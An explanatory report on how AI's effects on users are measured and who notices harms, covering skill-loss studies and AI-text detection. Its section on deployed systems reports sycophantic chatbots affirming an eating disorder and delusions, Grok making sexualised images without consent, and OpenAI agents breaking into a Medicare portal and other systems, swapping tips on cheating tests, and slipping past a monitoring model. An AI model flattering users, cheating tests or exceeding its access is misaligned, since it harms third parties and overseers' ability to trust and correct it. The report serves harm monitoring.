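People who practise with AI see good results while they have its help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group did better during practice, but after the researchers removed the assistant, that group solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the people who had practised alone. The difference is small, but anyone judging by the practice session would have expected the assisted group to score higher.

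*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar gap with logic puzzles, which people solved better with AI than they later did on their own. When working alone, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker puzzle-solvers may have asked more often.

Neither result shows what the learners believed about their own progress. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares students' beliefs with their test scores, and its result is the opposite of the programmers'. Students with access to AI scored higher on a test after a learning session but did not rate their own knowledge any higher than other students did, so they had missed a benefit. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI access were also more likely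 to break the test's rules, but a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations remained when the researchers excluded rule-breakers in different ways.

Users therefore sometimes overestimate a technology's benefits and sometimes underestimate them. The programmers thought a tool had helped when it hadn't, and the students didn't notice that one had. A simple explanation for both errors is that people are poor at judging what would have happened without the tool. A bias towards liking the technology would explain only the programmers' error.

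How people use AI seems to matter as well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin that randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The lowest scores came from people who had handed the work over to the AI, though they had chosen to work that way rather than being assigned to. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such trials, describes one with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned. The people using ChatGPT also checked their own progress less. If that is typical, the tool may weaken the habit people need to notice its effect on them.

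People may also forget how much of their work came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested 184 people and found that they misremembered what they had created with and without AI. Surveys that ask people how AI has affected their work rely on this memory.

Users do notice some effects. In a trial described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI to write an essay found the result less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were no less satisfied with it.

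### Heavy users who recognise AI writing

Users beat non-users most clearly at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read articles and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI system wrote the other half from the same headlines.

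The researchers began with five people from varied backgrounds and 60 articles. Four of the five never used AI for writing, and they did about as well as chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and all four did about as well as the fifth. The two groups compare as follows on the first 60 articles, with sensitivity calculated from each group's average rates.

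| | Four people who did not use AI for writing | Five frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles correctly identified | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 52% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The non-users did worse because they could not tell AI text from human text. They labeled about half of both as AI, so changing their threshold would not have helped. They were still nearly as confident as the frequent users. Many took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused. The non-users also expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true.

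The frequent users' majority vote was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or altered to seem more human. One of the five users caught only 17% of the ordinary articles from a newer OpenAI model and none of the altered ones, but the other four made up for these misses. The earlier example of the invented insider and outsider showed the same benefit of independent errors.

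Nine people is a very small sample, and the five frequent users also worked with words for a living, for example as editors or copywriters, which may partly explain their skill. Still, the researchers formed a hunch about who would do well after seeing the first high scorer, and the results of the next four people supported it.

Larger studies since then have not clearly repeated the result. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, asked 390 Japanese adults to judge eight comments on government proposals, seven of them written by AI. People who often used AI for writing were not clearly better at this than people who did not. Participants correctly identified about 44% of the AI texts, close to the 43% expected from random answers, since only three points on the seven-point answer scale counted as correct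 for an AI text. The data date from January 2025, and a survey of the general public may have included few people who edit AI text every day.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of AI-generated text, images and voices. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers were not confident that people could do better than chance. In six others, with 916 participants, the researchers concluded the opposite. One of the studies tested 104 adults on AI-generated images and found no significant effect of using AI tools. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that 1,054 people could not distinguish AI-written news from human-written news, though those who said they knew more about fake news did better.

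Feedback may explain why some users learn this skill and others don't. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts and asked which text in each pair a human had written. People who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate and better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. Those who received no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

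Using a product trains people to recognise its output, but not its effects on them. An editor who works on AI-generated text every day knows where it came from, so the job provides thousands of labelled examples. But nobody gets labelled examples of AI's effect on themselves. A programmer never sees the same working day with and without AI, and someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel doesn't find out how the week would have gone if it had disagreed.

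Frequent users should therefore be good at detecting harms that show in the output, such as a stock phrase or a familiar kind of invented fact. Their experience helps much less with detecting slow changes in skill or judgement. Non-users have no direct evidence of either kind of harm, and can help detect the slow changes mainly by serving in a comparison group.

### Do fresh eyes help?

If familiarity dulls attention, newcomers should notice things that experienced people miss. The best-known experiment on this is reported in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, and eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight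 at it.

Drew and his colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. The untrained group found 12% of the nodules, compared with 55% for the radiologists. The study is often cited as proof that experts are blind to the unexpected, but people without training were no better at noticing it.

Changing the instructions helped far more. In a later experiment, *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Lauren Williams and colleagues gave radiologists a scan with a large breast tumour. About two-thirds missed it when their task was to find lung nodules. When the researchers asked another group to report anything abnormal, almost all of that group found the tumour. A study in Ramos's review had a similar result, though with only 21 participants. People who knew they might be chatting with a bot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people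 who had no warning.

Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton reported in 1993 that students found fewer errors in their own essays than in other people's. Writers know what they meant, so they tend to read the intended word instead of the one on the page. But Betty Ann Levy had found in 1983 that people caught more errors in someone else's text if they had already read it. The writers' difficulty therefore seems to come from having produced the text, rather than from being familiar with it. This suggests that a technology's designers may overlook its faults more easily than its regular users do.

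Hospitals provide evidence on fresh eyes, because one anaesthetist may take over from another during a long operation. Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues (1982) collected reports of 1,089 mishaps and near misses in anaesthesia, 96 of which involved a relief anaesthetist. In 28 of these the change of staff had helped, usually because the newcomer spotted a problem, and in ten it had contributed to an error. These counts may overstate the benefit of fresh eyes, because the reports came from staff who remembered something worth telling, and information lost unnoticed in a handover would seldom have been reported.

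Later studies measured patients' outcomes. Philip Jones and colleagues (2018) examined about 313,000 major operations in Ontario. Among patients whose anaesthetist handed their care over completely to another, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of other patients. Longer and more difficult operations are more likely to involve a handover, and adjusting for such differences reduced the gap to about seven percentage points.

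Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022) then randomly assigned about 1,800 patients in Germany to have a handover or not. Similar serious outcomes affected 30% of patients with a handover and 33% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial doesn't support the alarming figure from Ontario, but it also gives no good evidence that newcomers make operations safer. Newcomers may catch some errors and lose some information, with little effect overall. The newcomer replaced the first anaesthetist in all of these studies, so the results can't show what a second observer would add if the first stayed.

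### Do non-users worry more?

In 2025 the Pew Research Center published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who work on AI. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts. Only a third of the public had ever used a chatbot, while almost all of the experts had. Heavy use may make people complacent, but the experts could also be less concerned because they make their living from AI or because they know more about it than most people, and the results don't show which.

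In another Pew survey that year, by contrast, young adults were more pessimistic than older people about some of AI's effects, even though they use it more. Among adults under 30, 61% thought that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that worry about AI had grown along with its use in 17 countries they surveyed before and after ChatGPT became popular. Evidently, people can use a technology more while liking it less, like the students who wanted TikTok to disappear.

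Even a clean comparison of users and non-users would not show how using a technology affects people's judgement, because worried people are less likely to start using it. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are worried about AI, that 30% of the worried and 70% of the others start using it, and that using it changes nobody's mind. Then 30% of users and 70% of non-users would be worried.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
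|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| Non-users | 350 | 150 | 70% |

In this example, using AI neither reassures people nor blinds them to its risks, yet a newspaper could report that non-users are more than twice as likely as users to be worried.

Being concerned about a technology also doesn't make someone accurate about its harms. The 51% of Americans who are more concerned than excited may be thinking of jobs, privacy or the end of the world, and they can be right about one and wrong about another. In signal detection terms, people who worry more could have a lower threshold for calling something harmful without being better at telling harmful things from harmless ones. The question's wording matters too, since teenagers told Pew much more often that social media harms their age group than that it harms them.

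Panels, which question the same people repeatedly, can solve part of the problem. Researchers could recruit people before they first used AI and ask what they expected it to do to their skills, mood and relationships. They could then measure those things for a few years, both in people who started using AI and in those who did not. This would show whether beliefs changed with use, and whose beliefs came closer to the measurements.

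Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different topics of conversation, but participants decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

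METR hopes to survey the same technical workers again. In its first survey, they typically predicted that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable. A second survey would show whether they still believe this in March 2027, but METR would need another experiment to find out whether it was true.

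## Who found the harms of deployed AI systems

Since 2025, several AI products have harmed people in ordinary use, and enough documents are now public to reconstruct who noticed first. Users noticed the most sudden of these harms within days. In the other cases, the first to notice were relatives, people shown in faked pictures, owners of computers that AI agents had broken into, or the developer's own staff.

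### GPT-4o's flattery

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger." According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company realised by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, changed its instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

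OpenAI's automated tests had favoured the update, and so had an A/B test in which a small number of users tried it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, yet the release process included no test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' ratings over the testers' unease. It now thinks such ratings also helped cause the flattery, because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal.

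So a few insiders sensed something first, and the company overruled them because users approved. The users who complained days later came from the same population, but ratings and complaints measure different things. A rating records how much one person liked one conversation, and people tend to rate flattering advice highly, as Cheng and colleagues found. When the company averages the ratings, a few irritated users barely change the result. But even a small share of users can produce many complaints. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if only one in 100,000 had complained, the company would have heard from 5,000 people.

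This case counts against the idea that users can't see a product's faults. It was an easy test, though, because the fault was visible in the output and appeared almost overnight. Users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before, and could see screenshots of it flattering other people. If OpenAI had introduced the same flattery in small steps over two years, users would have had no such comparison.

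The same users were also fond of GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many protested because they had come to regard the old model as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. By then, reporters had linked GPT-4o to a more serious problem.

### Chatbots and delusions

One of the earliest warnings came from Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist and ChatGPT user. In August 2023 he published an editorial suggesting that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to them. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he had a "gut feeling" about the risk after experimenting with ChatGPT. He had no cases, so this was a prediction, like Mansfield Clark's about leaded gasoline. Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that Østergaard's warning sounded speculative at the time.

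Families supplied many of the first cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. In April 2025 a teacher wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT was talking to her partner as if he were the next messiah, and other people replied with similar stories. Rolling Stone and the New York Times then investigated. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had gone into hospital after long conversations with a chatbot, founded a support group called the Human Line Project, which began collecting accounts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI.

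Relatives may recognise a delusion when the user can't. People hold delusions with great conviction, so they are unlikely to report them as mistakes. A partner remembers how that person used to sleep, work and talk, and hasn't spent weeks reading a chatbot's encouragement. But a user can also get a second opinion from another chatbot. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent about three weeks in 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether this was real, and it reassured him. He stopped believing it after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which had played no part in the conversation and replied that the theory was almost certainly false.

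Relatives are much less likely to notice what people hide from them. Raine's parents learned what he had been discussing with ChatGPT only when they searched his phone after his death. They allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents' figure is correct, the systems had recorded signs of danger that his family couldn't see, but nobody intervened.

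In October 2025, 26 months after Østergaard's editorial, OpenAI published estimates of how many users might be affected. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

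Only OpenAI could measure these rates, but the rates can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization. If the illness were as common among ChatGPT's users, about 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times OpenAI's estimate of how many showed signs of psychosis or mania.

Families' accounts have a similar weakness. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found that about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's users would develop one each year even if chatbots were harmless. Many would have discussed their delusions with ChatGPT, and relatives who read the conversations could easily blame it, as some parents blamed the MMR vaccine for autism. A real effect could also go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, there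 would be about 20,000 extra cases a year, but neither a family nor a psychiatrist could tell which cases those were.

The case for causation rests largely on chatbots being available all night and often agreeing with whatever the user believes. Sceptics reply that people entering a manic episode sleep little and talk a lot, so they may use a chatbot heavily because they are already ill. Delusions have also long incorporated new technologies such as radio and television. Hudon and Stip (2025) consider how chatbots might influence psychosis, but use "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label and don't propose a new illness. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" chatbots could cause delusions, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until researchers had tested it.

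He and his colleagues then searched the health records of about 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reports that they found more than 180 notes that mentioned chatbots. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by strengthening their delusions. The true number could be higher, since doctors may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer. It could be lower, because the team had no comparable patients who didn't use chatbots and so couldn't tell how many of the 38 would have got worse anyway.

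### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users could publicly ask it to edit photographs that other people had posted. From late December 2025, huge numbers of users asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes. These users got what they wanted, so a survey of their satisfaction would not have revealed the harm to the women.

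Women in the photographs were among the first to object. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that she had posted a picture of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that people were asking Grok to undress her in the picture. She had not asked Grok for anything, but she found out because she used X, and a woman without an account might never have known.

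Because Grok posted its images publicly, outsiders could count them:

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | Sampled 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | Nine days from 31 December | Estimated the share of 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
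| The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days from 29 December | Sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images, with AI to help classify them | About 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children |

The last two totals differ partly because the campaign group also counted men and children. It did not examine the original photographs or users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many of the 3 million images showed real people who had not consented. It extrapolated the figure for children from about 100 images in the sample. The group was also not neutral, since it had campaigned against X and X had sued it. But the newspaper's more cautious estimate was still well over a million.

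xAI had every request and every image, and it had some warning. In May 2025 journalists had reported that Grok would undress women in photographs if people asked. According to the New York Times, Grok's output rose from about 300,000 images in nine days to 4.4 million in the next nine, after Musk promoted the feature. On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". That could be true even if the campaign group's count was accurate, because an image can be sexualised without showing a naked person.

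X limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January. About five days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. That was about three weeks after the surge began and eight months after the first press reports. When Reuters journalists later tested Grok on photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images, even after they said that the people shown had not consented.

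### What Anthropic found in its users' conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Users have seldom complained about this harm. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

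The researchers started with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group for the researchers. In one group, Claude had answered "CONFIRMED" when people described elaborate plots against them. In another, it had written complete romantic messages for people and told them when to send them.

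| What the model found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

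Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. These users mostly went on believing them, so they had no reason to complain. Users who had apparently acted against their own values gave below-average ratings, often because they had already seen the results of their actions. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote, regretted it at once and told Claude "it wasn't me".

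This is good evidence that an embedded institution can find a harm its users miss, but the exact rates are doubtful. If the judge model had wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about 750 of the 1,140 severe cases. The researchers report that its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The judge was also a version of Claude, so it may share some of the blind spots of the models it was judging.

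Other limitations make the rates too low. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't detect a belief that grew over several months or regret that a user expressed only to a friend. The people who rate replies may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

OpenAI has reported a similar result on its alignment blog. AI judges reviewed its users' conversations and found some faults that appeared "imperceptible to human users". A fault that no user remarked on may be real or a false alarm by the judge. To find out which, somebody would have to follow the users and see what happened to them.

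Both studies required private conversations. An outside critic could have predicted the problem, as Østergaard did, but could not have measured how often it happened.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

In 2026, AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, began to harm people who had never used them. Some agents that OpenAI was testing and training with internet access broke into other organisations' computers to get information they needed for a task. These harms were sudden rather than diffuse, and they are useful here because their dates are unusually well documented.

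| Incident | First to notice | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use a German wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests | The wiki's moderators, who began deleting pages in June | Weeks before the press did, according to unnamed employees | Early September |
| An agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal on 19 June | OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | Late September |
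| Agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July |

Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems and analysed it largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it did not know whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after the announcement. OpenAI, as the developer, had the evidence needed to attribute the attack.

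The wiki case took longer to reach the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, and that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective worked out what had happened. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated such misbehaviour "largely as a research question" to be discussed in research publications.

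In the Medicare case, the insider, OpenAI, held the evidence first. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

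OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell the agency. On 10 September it emailed an address intended for tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

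Services Australia seems to have missed the intrusion into its own portal, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness that the agent had exploited. OpenAI had evidence of the breach for 54 days before noticing and recording it, then knew about it for 29 days without telling the victim. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, but only a duty or willingness to disclose would have shortened the second.

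The first kind of delay was common. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases from June, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical appeared several times in the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI therefore had a plain-language record of the problem, but it had assigned another AI model to check the agent's work, and that model did not consistently flag the behaviour.

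Outsiders also found incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that the non-profit research laboratory Transluce identified attacks on a university library, a data company and two more Australian government bodies. Transluce found strong evidence of such activity as early as March, months before the earliest incident OpenAI had acknowledged at the time. OpenAI had complete records, but its own search may have missed these attacks, or it may have known of them and not disclosed them.

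### Where the detectors stood

| Person or group | Uses it? | Exposed? | Depends on it? | Sees the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who complained about GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Their own chats and other people's screenshots |
| OpenAI's expert testers | Yes | In tests | Yes, for wages | The new model before release |
| Østergaard | Yes | Yes | No | His own chats, later patients' records |
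| Partners and parents | Not recorded | Through the user | No | Behaviour, and sometimes the chats |
| Women in Grok's images | X, but not necessarily Grok | Yes | No | Public posts |
| Groups that counted Grok's images | Not recorded | Not recorded | No | Public posts |
| Anthropic's researchers | Probably | Probably | Yes, for wages | Private conversations |
| Hugging Face | Not these agents | Yes | No | Its own systems |
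| OpenAI's security team | Not recorded | Partly, agents also breached OpenAI | Yes, for wages | Records of the agents' runs |
| Transluce and the Nightingale collective | Not recorded | No | No | Traces outside OpenAI |

Some non-users noticed harms early, but mostly because the harm had reached them. A woman shown in a faked picture and a company whose systems had been broken into both had direct evidence. Partners of chatbot users are the best example of how not using the technology can itself help, because they could compare the user with the person they had known before. But they were also close to the user, and a stranger who avoided chatbots would not have seen the change.

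Independence mattered more for publicizing harms than for finding them. Outsiders made the wiki incident public and counted Grok's images without asking xAI for permission. Anthropic is an exception, since it published evidence that its own product could harm people and that users liked some of the conversations most likely to harm them.

### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents rely on press reports, so they are much better at recording who told the public about a harm than who noticed it first. For example, an entry for the Medicare breach based on the first news stories would date from late September and probably credit the Australian government, although OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach in August.

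Incident counts also depend on what companies disclose. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports that OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework in September. By 16 October, OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. A researcher counting publicly known incidents from those two months would have found hardly any in August and more than a dozen in October.

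Another difficulty is that entries can differ greatly in scale. A database could count the Grok images and the Medicare breach as one incident each, even though the first involved perhaps 3 million images and the second a single portal. The conversations that Anthropic studied would hardly appear at all, because most of the people misled had not realised that they had been.

Databases are still good evidence that a type of harm can happen, and they can help investigators recognise it when it happens again. They can also show which victims get attention. But researchers need dated internal records to find out who noticed a harm first, and companies seldom publish those. The Medicare timeline is public only because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, asked the government for its emails and text messages.

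## Designing harm monitoring for AI

No single source of evidence would have revealed all the harms of deployed AI systems, so a monitoring system needs several and should use each for the harms it can reveal. Anthropic's researchers found risky conversations that users had praised, but couldn't see what those users did next. A woman could see her partner becoming deluded, but couldn't tell whether the same thing was happening in other homes.

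### What each source can show

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What people typed and what the system did | Life away from the product, and people without accounts | Bad advice, break-ins by AI agents |
| User ratings | Whether people liked a reply | Harms that people enjoy or don't notice | Sudden, irritating faults |
| Reports from non-users | Harm to themselves, or changes in someone they know | Private use, and how common the problem is | Delusions, faked pictures, unfair decisions |
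| Population statistics | Small changes across many people | The cause, unless there is a comparison group | Slow changes in skill or mental health |
| Staff disclosures | What a company already knows | Harms that nobody inside has noticed | Concealed harms |

*Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much a firm's staff use AI, accepts that logs record behaviour rather than experience. They can show where people stopped making progress with a tool, but not why. Staff who know that their employer is tracking their use may also open the tool without relying on it. More seriously, logs leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

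Non-users can fill part of that gap if they have somewhere to report. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes public channels where anyone affected by a particular AI system could submit reports about it, including relatives of ChatGPT's users and people who have applied to a bank for a loan. Whoever ran the channel would pool the reports and decide which patterns should lead to which responses. Social media already does some of this informally, but it favours faults that make good posts, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which was funny and easy to screenshot. A fault that affects a small group may never attract attention.

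Pooling reports matters most when AI makes decisions about people, because each person sees only one decision. EPIC's *Tracking of Real Algorithmic Harms in California as Enforcement Continues* (2025), a list of cases compiled by a privacy group, cites a survey in which 37% of landlords said they followed screening software's recommendations without review. A rejected applicant can't tell from one decision whether the software is unfair, but a thousand rejections might reveal a pattern if somebody also knew whom the landlords had accepted.

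Teachers, doctors and employers see many people, so they have a rough idea of what is usual. A teacher who has taught the same course for 20 years may notice that this year's students write better essays but can't explain them. But a doctor sees mostly people who are ill, and an employer who saves money with AI may not want to find that new staff are learning less. Reports from these groups are most useful when several people independently describe the same change.

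Reports of harm can rise because more people are using a product, even if it hasn't become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately. If reports rise from 100 to 200 while users rise from 10 million to 30 million, reports per million users fall from 10 to about 6.7. This would suggest that harm per user had fallen, unless people had become less willing to report it.

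Staff disclosures were essential in the opioid and social media cases. Rewards might produce more of them, as they seem to have done for health-care fraud.

### Keeping people to compare with

To attribute a slow change to AI, researchers need a comparison group that AI has affected less, and such groups are becoming scarce. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use AI, from ambient exposure, which comes from living among institutions and people that use it. For example, a hospital may use AI to decide how urgently to treat a patient who has never used a chatbot.

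The simplest comparison is between the same people before and after a product's launch. But *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) warns that outcomes may change for other reasons at the same time, so researchers should at least report earlier trends and any change in who is in the group. Nobody can collect a baseline after the launch, so schools and health services need to keep suitable records before they know what they will need them for.

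Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used school records from one Chinese county to study 26,811 students, about 80% of whom started using generative AI between 2022 and 2025. They compared the change in these students' marks after they started using AI with the change over the same period among students who never used it. After six months with AI, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores in closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. A teacher who looked only at the homework would have thought that students were learning more. The full effect on school and college entrance exams took about two years to appear, so a short trial would have missed much of it.

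The drop in monthly exam scores is very large, at 1.4 standard deviations of students' average marks, or about half that relative to the spread within single subjects. Students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were losing interest in school and would have done worse anyway. Some may also have hidden their use from a survey sent by their teachers, which would make the measured effect too small. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay that uses data from the study, points out that students who never used AI scored almost the same as students had before AI arrived, which is some evidence that the comparison group hadn't changed much. Such a group will be harder to find once the few remaining non-users are people with unusual reasons for avoiding AI.

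A company could prevent much of this self-selection by choosing at random who gets a new feature first, or by keeping a random few per cent of users on the old version for a year. *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design*, a newsletter article, objects that ethics boards and the people affected would probably oppose withholding a helpful service at random. It suggests studying the staggered releases that companies already carry out instead. The objection is strong when the benefit is well established, as it might be for a medical tool, but weaker for a new chatbot personality, since nobody knows yet whether people are better off with it.

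Random assignment doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. In OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, the flattering version did better because users liked it. A test for harms that develop slowly would have to run for months and measure sleep, skills or friendships.

When nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can still study non-users by paying some people to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and paid them at a rate of $40 a week. Although most used ChatGPT mainly for tasks rather than company, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions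 they would otherwise have put to AI. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day.

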